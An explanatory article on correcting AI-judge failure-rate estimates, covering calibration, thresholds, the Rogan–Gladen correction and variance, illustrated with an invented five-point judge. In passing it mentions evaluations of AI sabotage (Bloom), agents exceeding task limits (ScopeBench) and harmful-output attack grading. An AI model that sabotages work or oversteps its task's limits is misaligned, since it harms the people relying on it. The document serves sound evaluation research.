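# Estimating failure rates from continuous AI-judge scores instead of thresholded verdicts

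## Judge scores, verdicts and failure rates

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Developers and safety researchers use judges to estimate how often a model fails, because this takes many graded responses and expert graders are slow and expensive. A failure is whatever the evaluator counts as one, such as instructions for a weapon, a wrong answer, or flattery of a user with delusions. The judge reads each response and gives it a numerical score. Evaluators usually report the share of responses that score above a cut-off. The judge's mistakes affect this share, and the cut-off discards the difference between a response just above it and one far above it. Epidemiologists faced the problem of grading mistakes decades ago with imperfect medical tests, and their correction is the starting point for judges too.

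### Two samples and one unknown

The failure rate is the true share of responses that fail by the expert standard. Epidemiologists call the equivalent share of patients prevalence. To estimate the failure rate, an evaluator typically has a large target sample, with only a judge score for each response, and a small labelled sample, with both a judge score and an expert's label (failure or acceptable) for each response. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the labelled sample alone gives a noisy estimate because it is small, while the target sample alone gives a biased one because judges err in systematic ways, for instance by avoiding the extreme categories of a scale.

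A study can have far more judge scores than human labels. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that generates test scenarios for an unwanted behaviour, such as sabotage, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Their main metric, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. They tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three suites of 100 transcripts for each combination of model and behaviour, for a total of 19,200 judge scores. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand.

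Those 40 transcripts spanned 12 behaviours, and the team used them to compare 11 candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. This is decent evidence that Opus 4.1 orders transcripts much as people do. It does not measure how far the share scoring 7 or more is from the true share for a given behaviour, and about three labels per behaviour would hardly be enough to estimate that. Anthropic, the AI company behind the tool, argues that agreement at the two ends of the scale matters most, since evaluators often apply a threshold anyway. That is fair as long as few transcripts score near the threshold, because a transcript that deserves a 7 but gets a 6 is not counted.

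### Three forms of judge score

The simplest judge score is a rating. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a paper on how researchers grade attempts to draw harmful output from a model, reprints a prompt for rating harmfulness from 1 to 5, to one decimal place. The prompt gives no criteria for the numbers and includes only the response, not the request behind it. Another reprinted prompt allows only "safe" or "unsafe" as an answer, so the judge applies the threshold itself and the evaluator never sees a score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100, though it used only about 20 distinct values.

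A judge can also state a probability in words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this verbalized confidence and gives "I am 80% sure" as an example. To estimate failure rates, the evaluator would ask the judge how likely the response is to fail.

The third form comes from inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A larger logit means a likelier token. The evaluator asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response promotes violence, and reads off the logits for "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer belongs. With a for the logit of "yes" and b for the logit of "no", the judge score is

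score = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If a is 2 and b is 0, the score is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. The division leaves out any probability the model put on other tokens, so "yes" and "no" add up to one. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters that uses this formula with a threshold of 0.5, which selects the more likely of the two tokens.

For verdicts longer than one token, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each permitted verdict, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. A model may also write the same verdict in several ways ("Yes", "yes", "YES"), so *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the most likely tokens that contain "yes", does the same for "no", and uses the two sums.

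String matching of this kind can count the wrong tokens. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) checked the vocabulary of the Gemma 3 model and found 765 tokens that a naive rule would count as "no", including "November". The miscounted tokens did little harm in their tests, which covered six combinations of model and dataset. Switching from the naive rule to exact matching changed the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one by at most about 0.001. Their judge is asked whether an answer is right, so a failure score would be one minus theirs. Scoring is also constrained by access, since commercial interfaces typically return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

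A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability of failure only if it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of all responses with a score of 0.8 are failures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated probabilities are badly calibrated, or the reverse. When GPT-5 had to pick the better of two responses, Landesberg found an average calibration error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This result covers one judge on one dataset, and the task was comparing responses rather than grading them, so it doesn't show that stated probabilities are better in general. But both errors are large enough that averaging the raw probabilities would not give a reliable failure rate.

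### From score to verdict

Suppose a hypothetical judge rates a model's responses from 1 to 5, where a higher score means a failure is more likely. The model's true failure rate is 10%. The judge tends to give failures high scores and acceptable responses low ones, but the two groups' scores overlap considerably.

| Judge score | Share among failures | Share among acceptable responses | Share in the target sample |
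|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.058 |

The two middle columns are the class score distributions. The last column combines them in a mixture of 10% failures and 90% acceptable responses. For example, its entry for a score of 4 is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.102. An evaluator sees only the last column on the target sample and has to estimate the middle two from the labelled sample.

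A threshold turns the score into a verdict. The response is flagged if its score reaches the threshold and passed otherwise. Gulati and Wunder call this yes or no a "one-bit degradation" of the token probability behind it. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the verdict flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags, which is one minus what medical papers call specificity. With a threshold of 4, the sensitivity is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 and the false-positive rate is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

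Youden's J is the share of failures that the verdict flags minus the share of acceptable responses that it flags, here 0.60. A perfect verdict has a J of 1. If the two shares are equal, J is 0 and the verdict carries no information about the failure rate.

Lowering the threshold flags more of everything, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate rise together.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Youden's J | Flagged share of the target sample |
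|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.058 |
| 4 or more | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.160 |
| 3 or more | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.310 |
| 2 or more | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.545 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. It runs from the corner where nothing is flagged to the corner where everything is. A useless score gives a straight diagonal between these corners, and Youden's J is the curve's height above that diagonal at a given threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly drawn failure scores higher than a randomly drawn acceptable response, with ties counting half. For the invented judge, the area is about 0.88.

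### Why the flagged share misleads

The model fails 10% of the time, but the four flagged shares in the last column of the second table range from 5.8% to 54.5%, depending on where the evaluator sets the threshold.

Of every 1,000 responses, 100 are failures and 900 are acceptable. At "4 or more", the verdict flags 70 of the failures and 90 of the acceptable responses, so the flagged share is 16% when the true failure rate is 10%. The 30 missed failures offset only part of the 90 false alarms, and the two kinds of error would cancel only by chance. A larger target sample does not help, because the flagged share still converges to 16%.

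*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows which way the bias goes, using formulas for accuracy. Restated for failures, the flagged share is too high when the failure rate is below a crossing point and too low when it is above. The crossing point is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate (one minus sensitivity). At "4 or more" that is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. Safety evaluators often look for failures much rarer than that, in which case false alarms from the large acceptable majority far outnumber the misses.

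The bias also distorts comparisons. If a developer cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the flagged share falls only from 16% to 13%, because the judge's errors multiply every true difference by Youden's J. The distortion is worse if the judge is harsher on one model's style than on another's. In tests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Lee and colleagues found that raw judge verdicts could rank models in the wrong order. They also simulated a judge with error rates of 30% and 10% on 1,000 target responses. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw share almost never contained the true value, except at the few accuracies where the judge's errors cancelled out.

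### The Rogan–Gladen correction

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), the paper by Rogan and Gladen that gave the correction its name, already called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence. The remedy is to run the arithmetic above backwards. Write π for the failure rate, q for the flagged share, Se for sensitivity and FPR for the false-positive rate. Flagged responses are either failures or acceptable, so

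q = π × Se + (1 − π) × FPR

q − FPR = π × (Se − FPR)

π = (q − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.60 at the "4 or more" threshold. The judge flags 16% of responses at this threshold. The evaluator subtracts the 10% it would flag even if no response failed, then divides by 0.60 to get the true rate: (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.10.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate from the labelled sample, by counting how many failures and how many acceptable responses the verdict flags. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its false-positive rate at 0.031. The corrected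 prevalence is 2.4%, so more than half of the positives were probably false. When a condition is rare, the uncorrected rate can be misleading even if the test is far more accurate than most AI judges. The standard error of the corrected estimate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

Edwards and colleagues also describe when the formula fails. If sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, the denominator is zero and the flagged share is the same whatever the prevalence. If the verdict flags failures less often than acceptable responses, the formula still works because J and the numerator are both negative. Estimates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the invented judge had flagged only 8% of a target sample at "4 or more", the corrected rate would be (0.08 − 0.10) / 0.60, or about −3%.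 A negative estimate can occur by chance when failures are rare, but it can also mean that the error rates from the labelled sample do not hold for the target sample, and the formula gives no other sign of this.

The correction can be applied at any of the four thresholds. In the invented example, "5 only" gives (0.058 − 0.02) / 0.38 = 0.10 and "2 or more" gives (0.545 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.10. With real samples the four estimates would differ, and some would have much more variance than others. Researchers disagree about what to do with the scores. One option is to keep the verdict and correct it, either at one well-chosen threshold or at several, combining the estimates. Another is to drop the threshold and find the mixture of the two class score distributions that best matches the scores in the target sample. The weight on the failure distribution is then the estimated failure rate. A third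 is to use the labelled sample to estimate the probability of failure at each score, then average those probabilities over the target sample. Chen and colleagues call this "impute-then-average".

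## One threshold with an error correction

In the simplest option, the evaluator picks one threshold, counts the flagged responses and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues make the fullest case for doing this with AI judges. The method appeals largely because the evaluator needs to know so little to use it.

The evaluator has to estimate only two numbers about the judge, its sensitivity and its false-positive rate. A method that uses the full score distributions of the invented five-point judge has to estimate eight from the same labels, because each of the two classes has four free numbers. A score from 0 to 100 requires either many more numbers or an assumption about the shape of the distributions. The correction doesn't require a model of the scores. The estimate and its confidence interval both have closed-form formulas, and Lee and colleagues' function for the interval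 is about ten lines of Python.

The correction also works when the judge returns only a label. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a labelled set, and the team used those counts to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, applies the same formula to a judge that flags too many violations. It reports the uncorrected estimate as its main result and the corrected one, which relies on error rates from a pilot audit, as a sensitivity analysis.

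Finally, an evaluator can in principle measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model, even if the models fail at different rates. As Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, this saves labels only if the judge has the same error rates on every model's responses.

The price of all this is variance, and the threshold has a large effect on it.

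### Variance with known error rates

Suppose the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate exactly. The only random quantity in the correction is then the flagged share. Write Q for its expected value (q in the correction above), F for the false-positive rate, J for Youden's J and n for the number of target responses. The judge flags each response with probability Q, so the observed share has variance Q(1 − Q)/n. The correction subtracts F, which is a constant and leaves the variance alone, then divides by J, which divides the variance by J²:

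variance = Q(1 − Q) / (nJ²)

Multiplying the variance by n gives the variance constant, Q(1 − Q)/J², which lets us compare thresholds without fixing the size of the target sample. The table shows this constant for the invented judge at a failure rate of 10%, with the standard error for 2,000 target responses. The last column is explained below.

| Threshold | Q | J | Variance constant | Standard error (percentage points) | Phi |
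|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.058 | 0.38 | 0.378 | 1.4 | 0.488 |
| 4 or more | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.373 | 1.4 | 0.491 |
| 3 or more | 0.310 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 1.7 | 0.389 |
| 2 or more | 0.545 | 0.45 | 1.225 | 2.5 | 0.271 |

The thresholds "3 or more" and "4 or more" have the same J, but "3 or more" has a 59% higher variance because it flags 31% of responses instead of 16%. A yes-or-no count is noisier the closer the flagged share is to one half. "5 only" has a much smaller J, but it flags so few responses that its variance is almost as low as the best threshold's.

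Patrone and Kearsley (2022), in *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, studied the same expression for antibody tests. They looked for the set of test results that minimizes it, and proved that for a continuous measurement the expression grows without limit as the flagged share approaches 0 or 1. The best set depends on the prevalence, which the study is meant to estimate, so any rule for choosing a threshold must account for this circularity.

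The variance constant also has a useful split:

Q(1 − Q)/J² = π(1 − π) + [π Se(1 − Se) + (1 − π)F(1 − F)]/J²

The first part is the variance the estimate would have even if an expert graded every response, because the model could have produced different responses. It is 0.09 at a failure rate of 10%. The second part comes from the judge's mistakes. At a threshold of "4 or more" it is 0.283, about three quarters of the total variance.

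An evaluator who wants the failure rate among these 2,000 responses, rather than the model's general rate, can drop the first part. The second part remains even though the judge has graded every response. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derived this in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* and warn that the standard adjustment for a finite population makes the variance too small. In the invented example, dropping the first part lowers the standard error only from 1.37 to 1.19 percentage points.

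### Why the best threshold has the highest phi

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the verdict and the expert label, each equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. When the error rates are known, the threshold with the highest phi always gives the corrected failure-rate estimate the lowest variance.

The proof takes a few lines. A response both fails and gets flagged with probability π × Se. The covariance of verdict and label is this probability minus the product of the two averages:

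covariance = π Se − πQ

Substituting Q = π Se + (1 − π)F gives

covariance = π(1 − π)(Se − F) = π(1 − π)J

Chen and colleagues use the same expression. The verdict has variance Q(1 − Q) and the label has variance π(1 − π). A squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by both variances, so

φ² = π(1 − π)J² / [Q(1 − Q)]

and therefore

Q(1 − Q)/J² = π(1 − π)/φ²

The left side is the variance constant. On the right, π(1 − π) is the same at every threshold, so the variance constant is lowest where φ² is highest. For any judge that does better than chance, φ is positive, so this is also the threshold where φ is highest.

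If the error rates are known, n judged responses contain as much information about the failure rate as nφ² expert-graded ones. At the "4 or more" threshold, φ² is 0.241, so 2,000 verdicts are about as informative as 482 expert labels.

Phi has to be calculated at the target's failure rate, because π appears in the formula both directly and through Q. If half of all responses failed, the same judge would have a phi of 0.61 at "4 or more" and 0.47 at "5 only", the lowest phi of the four thresholds. At a failure rate of 2% the order reverses, with 0.27 at "4 or more" and 0.32 at "5 only". A labelled sample often has a far higher failure rate than the target sample, so an evaluator should use it to estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate, then put those into the formula with a plausible π, rather than take phi directly from the labelled sample.

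### Variance with estimated error rates

Estimating the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate adds two terms to the variance. The estimated sensitivity is a proportion of the m₁ labelled failures, so its variance is Se(1 − Se)/m₁. The estimated false-positive rate is a proportion of the m₀ labelled acceptable responses, so its variance is F(1 − F)/m₀.

Small errors in the three estimates affect the corrected failure rate as follows:

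- If the flagged share is too high by d, the corrected rate is too high by d/J.
- If the sensitivity is too high by d, the corrected rate is too low by πd/J.
- If the false-positive rate is too high by d, the corrected rate is too low by (1 − π)d/J.

The three estimates come from separate sets of responses, so their errors are independent. Squaring each multiplier and adding up the variances gives

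variance = Q(1 − Q)/(nJ²) + [π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² F(1 − F)/m₀]/J²

Statisticians call this way of tracing small errors the delta method. Edwards and colleagues credit both variance formulas to Rogan and Gladen's original paper.

The first term is the variance from the previous formula, and it shrinks as the judge grades more target responses. The other two shrink only with more expert labels. An error in the estimated sensitivity affects only the failures in the target sample, so its term is weighted by π². An error in the estimated false-positive rate affects only the acceptable responses, so its term is weighted by (1 − π)². At a failure rate of 10%, these weights are 0.01 and 0.81.

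At a threshold of "4 or more" with 100 labels per class, an error of one standard error in the estimated false-positive rate changes the corrected failure rate much more than one in the estimated sensitivity. The estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If it comes out one standard error too high, at 13% instead of 10%, the corrected failure rate falls from 10% to (0.16 − 0.13)/(0.70 − 0.13), or 5.3%. If the sensitivity comes out one standard error too low, at 65.4% instead of 70%, the corrected rate rises only to 10.8%.

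The next table gives the size of each term for 2,000 target responses and 100 labels per class. The three middle columns are variances in squared percentage points.

| Threshold | From the flagged share | From sensitivity | From the false-positive rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 1.9 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 or more | 1.9 | 0.6 | 20.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 or more | 3.0 | 0.4 | 42.2 | 6.7 |
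| 2 or more | 6.1 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 10.3 |

The false-positive rate contributes most of the variance at every threshold, and the best threshold has moved from "4 or more" to "5 only". Going up one point on the scale reduces F(1 − F) by a factor of 4.6, from 0.09 to 0.0196, but reduces J² by a factor of only 2.5, from 0.36 to 0.144. The stricter threshold therefore gives a lower variance, even though it misses 60% of failures. Low sensitivity does little harm here as long as the evaluator knows roughly how low it is.

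Judging a larger target sample would hardly help, because even with an unlimited sample the standard error at "5 only" would still be 3.6 percentage points. In Edwards and colleagues' HIV survey, too, uncertainty about the false-positive rate makes up about 80% of the variance.

An evaluator who treats the estimated error rates as known would report a standard error of 1.4 points at "5 only" when the real one is 3.8. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticised Covid-19 surveys for doing this, because researchers never know a test's error rates with certainty.

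Lee and colleagues suggest getting more out of a fixed number of labels by splitting them unequally between the classes. The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, for instance ten responses of each class, to get rough error rates. A formula then divides the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. With 200 labels and "5 only", the best split is about 56 failures and 144 acceptable responses, which lowers the standard error from 3.8 to 3.5 points. At "4 or more", the best split is about 29 failures and 171 acceptable responses, which lowers it from 4.8 to 4.0 points. The gain is worthwhile, but it does not change which threshold is best.

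### Confidence intervals and impossible estimates

The standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.5% to 17.5% at "5 only". This interval can be badly wrong when the judge rarely flags acceptable responses. With a false-positive rate of 2% and 100 responses labeled acceptable, there is a 13% chance of seeing no false alarms. The estimated false-positive rate and its estimated variance would then both be zero, so the largest term in the formula would drop out. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because of its normal approximation, and that several alternatives treat the error rates as known.

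Lee and colleagues deal with this by using an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. Before the calculation, it adds one imaginary flagged response and one imaginary unflagged response to each labelled class, and about two of each to the target sample. It also shifts the centre slightly and cuts off values below 0 or above 1. Suppose the invented judge flags 116 of 2,000 target responses, 40 of 100 labelled failures and 2 of 100 labelled acceptable responses. The interval then runs from 0% to 16.6%, so 2,000 judged responses and 200 expert labels do not rule out a failure rate near zero. The imaginary flagged response added to the acceptable class raises the estimated false-positive rate from 2% to 2.9%, which alone lowers the centre by about two points.

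The interval is wide, but it appears to contain the true value as often as it should. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with 200 labels, it did so about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels, it contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. Its average length there was between 18 and 27 percentage points, depending on the model.

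A Bayesian calculation handles zero counts similarly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) puts a prior distribution on the true rate and both error rates, updates it with the observed counts and takes 200,000 random draws from the posterior. A judge that missed no failures in the labelled sample therefore does not get a sensitivity of exactly one. The corrected difference between two arms of the study's experiment had an interval from −0.146 to +0.197, and the paper concludes that this difference cannot support a headline result.

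Small labelled samples also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the estimate of specificity came from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The usual fix is to report a negative estimate as zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this whenever the flagged share is below the judge's false-positive rate of 3.2%.

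Cutting off negative values biases estimates upward when failures are rare, because it removes the low errors and keeps the high ones. Ge and colleagues simulated ten tests from a population of 100 with a true prevalence of 10%, using a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 15%. The average estimate was 13.7%. An evaluator who plans to average or subtract corrected rates should therefore keep the negative ones.

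### What the labels can do without the judge

The worked example assumed 100 labelled failures. At a failure rate of 10%, experts would have to grade about 1,000 randomly chosen responses to find that many. The share of failures among those 1,000 already estimates the failure rate without a judge, and its standard error is 0.9 percentage points, a quarter of the corrected estimate's.

The correction therefore makes most sense when the labelled failures come from outside the target sample, such as from an evaluation of an earlier model or from prompts designed to provoke failures. The failure rate in such data can't be used to estimate the target's failure rate, but the judge's error rates may still apply to the target sample.

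If the labels are instead a random sample of the same kind of responses as the target, the phi rule returns. The part of the variance that comes from the labels becomes approximately

π(1 − π)(1 − φ²)/(mφ²)

where m is the total number of labels. Both parts of the variance now fall as phi rises, so the threshold with the highest phi is best again. With 200 random labels, about 20 of them failures, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points at both "4 or more" and "5 only". The move to the stricter threshold in the earlier example thus depended partly on having as many labelled failures as acceptable responses, which left too few of the latter to pin down the false-positive rate.

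The simple share of failures among the same 200 labels has a standard error of 2.1 points, about half that of the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues derived the conditions under which the corrected estimate has the lower variance. When the target sample is unlimited and the labelled sample is large, φ² must be above one half, which means φ must be above 0.71. The invented judge has a φ of 0.49. At a failure rate of 10%, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes would need to be right about 93% of the time on each to meet the condition.

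None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the judge. People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, so a judge might do better on clearly defined failures.

If the labelled responses are a random sample, an evaluator can also use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which averages the judge's verdicts over the target sample and corrects the average with the errors seen on the labelled responses. Chen and colleagues prove that with random labelling and an imperfect judge, PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as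 labels. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 percentage points long on average, so they gave almost no information. A tuned version of PPI gave intervals of 27 to 30 points with close to the intended coverage. The gap comes from the Rogan–Gladen correction's division by a small J, and not from the threshold, because both methods used the same yes-or-no verdicts. Lee and colleagues respond that PPI becomes biased if the failure rate differs between the labelled and target samples, which is a good reason to prefer their method for old labels but not for fresh random ones.

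The correction can make the estimate worse. Fiedler cites a veterinary epidemiologist, Greiner, who showed in 2003 that the corrected estimate sometimes has a larger mean squared error than the raw flagged share. For example, the invented judge's flagged share at "5 only" is 5.8%, about 4.2 points below the true rate. With only 50 labels per class, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.2 points, so on average it is further from the true rate. However, more labels don't reduce the raw share's error, and the evaluator can't know the size of that error without labels.

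Lee and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they ranked six models by win rate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw verdicts put all six in the right order in 86% of random splits, and the corrected rates did so in 46%. The raw ranking was already good, and the correction mainly added noise from the small labelled sample. When they raised the labelled share from 10% to 40%, the corrected rates gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw verdicts. For two weaker judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction helped even with the small labelled sample.

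A low J increases the variance of the corrected rate, because J² divides all three terms of that variance. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, the judge's estimated J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. When the correction used separate error rates for each model, the interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −0.64 to +0.53, while the true difference was 0.05. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its own confidence interval alongside any corrected rate, and making a weaker claim when J is low.

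## Choosing the threshold, or combining several

The invented judge allows only four thresholds. A judge that returns a probability can allow almost as many thresholds as there are responses, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing one. The best-known rules come from medicine and from quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates the share of items in each class instead of classifying each item. Forman, who named the field, worked on the problem in the 2000s at HP, which wanted to track how common different support problems were.

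### Five rules on the ROC curve

The most common rule is to pick the threshold with the highest J, which is the point on the ROC curve farthest above the diagonal. Medical researchers call this the Youden threshold, and Forman called the rule MAX.

The slope of the curve determines where this point lies. As de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026) explain in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, the slope at a given score equals the likelihood ratio, which is the score's frequency among failures divided by its frequency among acceptable responses. Lowering the threshold to include that score raises J if the ratio is above one, because sensitivity rises more than the false-positive rate, and lowers J if the ratio is below one. For the invented judge, the ratios for scores 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.4, 1, 3.75 and 20. A score of 3 is equally common in both classes, so "3 or more" and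 "4 or more" have the same J.

Firat (2016) lists Forman's other rules in *Unified Framework for Quantification*. The rule called X uses the threshold where the share of failures missed equals the share of acceptable responses flagged. On the plot, this is where the curve crosses the diagonal from top left to bottom right. T50 uses the threshold that flags half of all failures. Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani (2021), who built the open-source library *QuaPy*, describe these rules as heuristics for keeping J away from zero, where the correction becomes unstable.

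An evaluator can also cap the false-positive rate in advance, for instance at 5%, or calculate the variance of the corrected rate at every threshold and choose the threshold where it is lowest. The position of this minimum-variance threshold on the curve depends on the failure rate.

| Rule | Point on the ROC curve | Choice for the invented judge |
|---|---|---|
| Highest J (Youden, MAX) | Farthest above the diagonal, where the slope is one | "3 or more" and "4 or more" tie |
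| Equal error rates (X) | On the falling diagonal | "3 or more" |
| Sensitivity of one half (T50) | At a height of 0.5 | "5 only" |
| False-positive rate of at most 5% | On or left of a vertical line at 0.05 | "5 only" |
| Minimum variance, error rates known | Depends on the failure rate | "4 or more" at a failure rate of 10% |

With so few thresholds, X and T50 can only take the nearest one.

The threshold with the fewest wrong verdicts is different again. De Paula and colleagues show that if missed failures and false alarms are equally bad, this threshold lies where the likelihood ratio equals the number of acceptable responses per failure. At a failure rate of 15%, that number is 5.7, so the best threshold for the invented judge is "5 only", where 10.7% of verdicts are wrong, compared with 13.0% at "4 or more". However, the corrected failure rate has 15% more variance at "5 only", even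 when the error rates are known. A threshold that works well for blocking individual responses is therefore not always the best one for estimating how often a model fails.

### The case for Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators should choose both judges and thresholds by J. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

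Their main argument is that a higher J makes differences between models easier to detect, because the difference in failure rates that a judge measures is the true difference multiplied by J. They also want a metric that, like J, doesn't depend on the proportion of failures in the labelled sample. Accuracy, precision (the share of flagged responses that are failures) and the F1 score (which combines precision with sensitivity) all depend on it. This matters because labelled samples are usually unbalanced, and evaluators can't easily fix that when failures are rare.

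They tested the idea in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three candidate judges with random error rates and five models with failure rates between 1% and 50%. In 75% of scenarios, choosing the judge by balanced accuracy on 800 labels picked the one that best ranked the models. The figure was 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

This is good evidence against accuracy and F1, but weaker evidence for J as a way to set a threshold. The simulation drew sensitivity and the false-positive rate independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so the candidate judges differed much more in quality than the thresholds of a single judge do. The simulation also didn't include phi.

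The argument also leaves out noise. The difference between two models' flagged shares is J times the true difference, but its random error depends on Q(1 − Q), where Q is the flagged share. Detecting a small difference therefore requires a low Q(1 − Q)/J², the same variance constant as for the corrected rate. On the invented judge, J gives no reason to prefer "4 or more" to "3 or more", although "3 or more" has 59% more variance.

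An example from Collot and colleagues shows the problem. In a labelled sample where 20% of responses are failures, Judge A has a sensitivity of 25% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Judge B has a sensitivity of 20% and no false positives. Balanced accuracy favours Judge A, since its J is 0.225 and Judge B's is 0.20, and Collot and colleagues call this the correct choice. But if these error rates are exact, the variance constant is 1.29 for Judge A and 0.96 for Judge B. Judge B has the lower variance at every failure rate below about 62%, which includes the whole range in the simulation. In their other example, the judges' J values are 0.61 and 0.49, but their variance constants are almost the same, at 0.418 and 0.425.

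With a continuous score, we can tell whether the Youden threshold is too strict or too lenient. J is flat at its peak, so a small change in the threshold hardly affects J but does change the flagged share, Q. If the Youden threshold flags less than half of the target sample, a slightly stricter one lowers the variance, and if it flags more than half, a slightly more lenient one does, because Q moves further from one half in both cases. Safety evaluators usually look for rare failures, so they should generally choose a threshold stricter than Youden's.

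Firat describes a rule by Friedman that is meant to minimize the variance of the estimated share. It flags an item if its estimated probability of belonging to a class is at least that class's share of the training data. If those probabilities are calibrated, then by Bayes' rule this is the same as flagging every item with a likelihood ratio of at least one, which is the Youden threshold. That threshold minimizes Q(1 − Q)/J² only if it flags half of the target sample.

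Youden's threshold requires no guess about the failure rate, so it's a sensible default when the evaluator knows nothing about that rate. Usually, though, the flagged shares already give a rough idea of it.

### The best region of scores

Patrone and Kearsley point out that the correction can use any set of scores, not just those above a threshold. The evaluator counts the share of target responses with a score in the set, then subtracts and divides as before, using the shares of acceptable responses and failures in the set. Those two shares must differ. For example, the set "exactly 4" contains 10.2% of the invented judge's target responses, 30% of failures and 8% of acceptable responses. The corrected rate is (0.102 − 0.08)/(0.30 − 0.08), which is 10%. The estimate is unbiased but imprecise, with a variance constant of 1.89.

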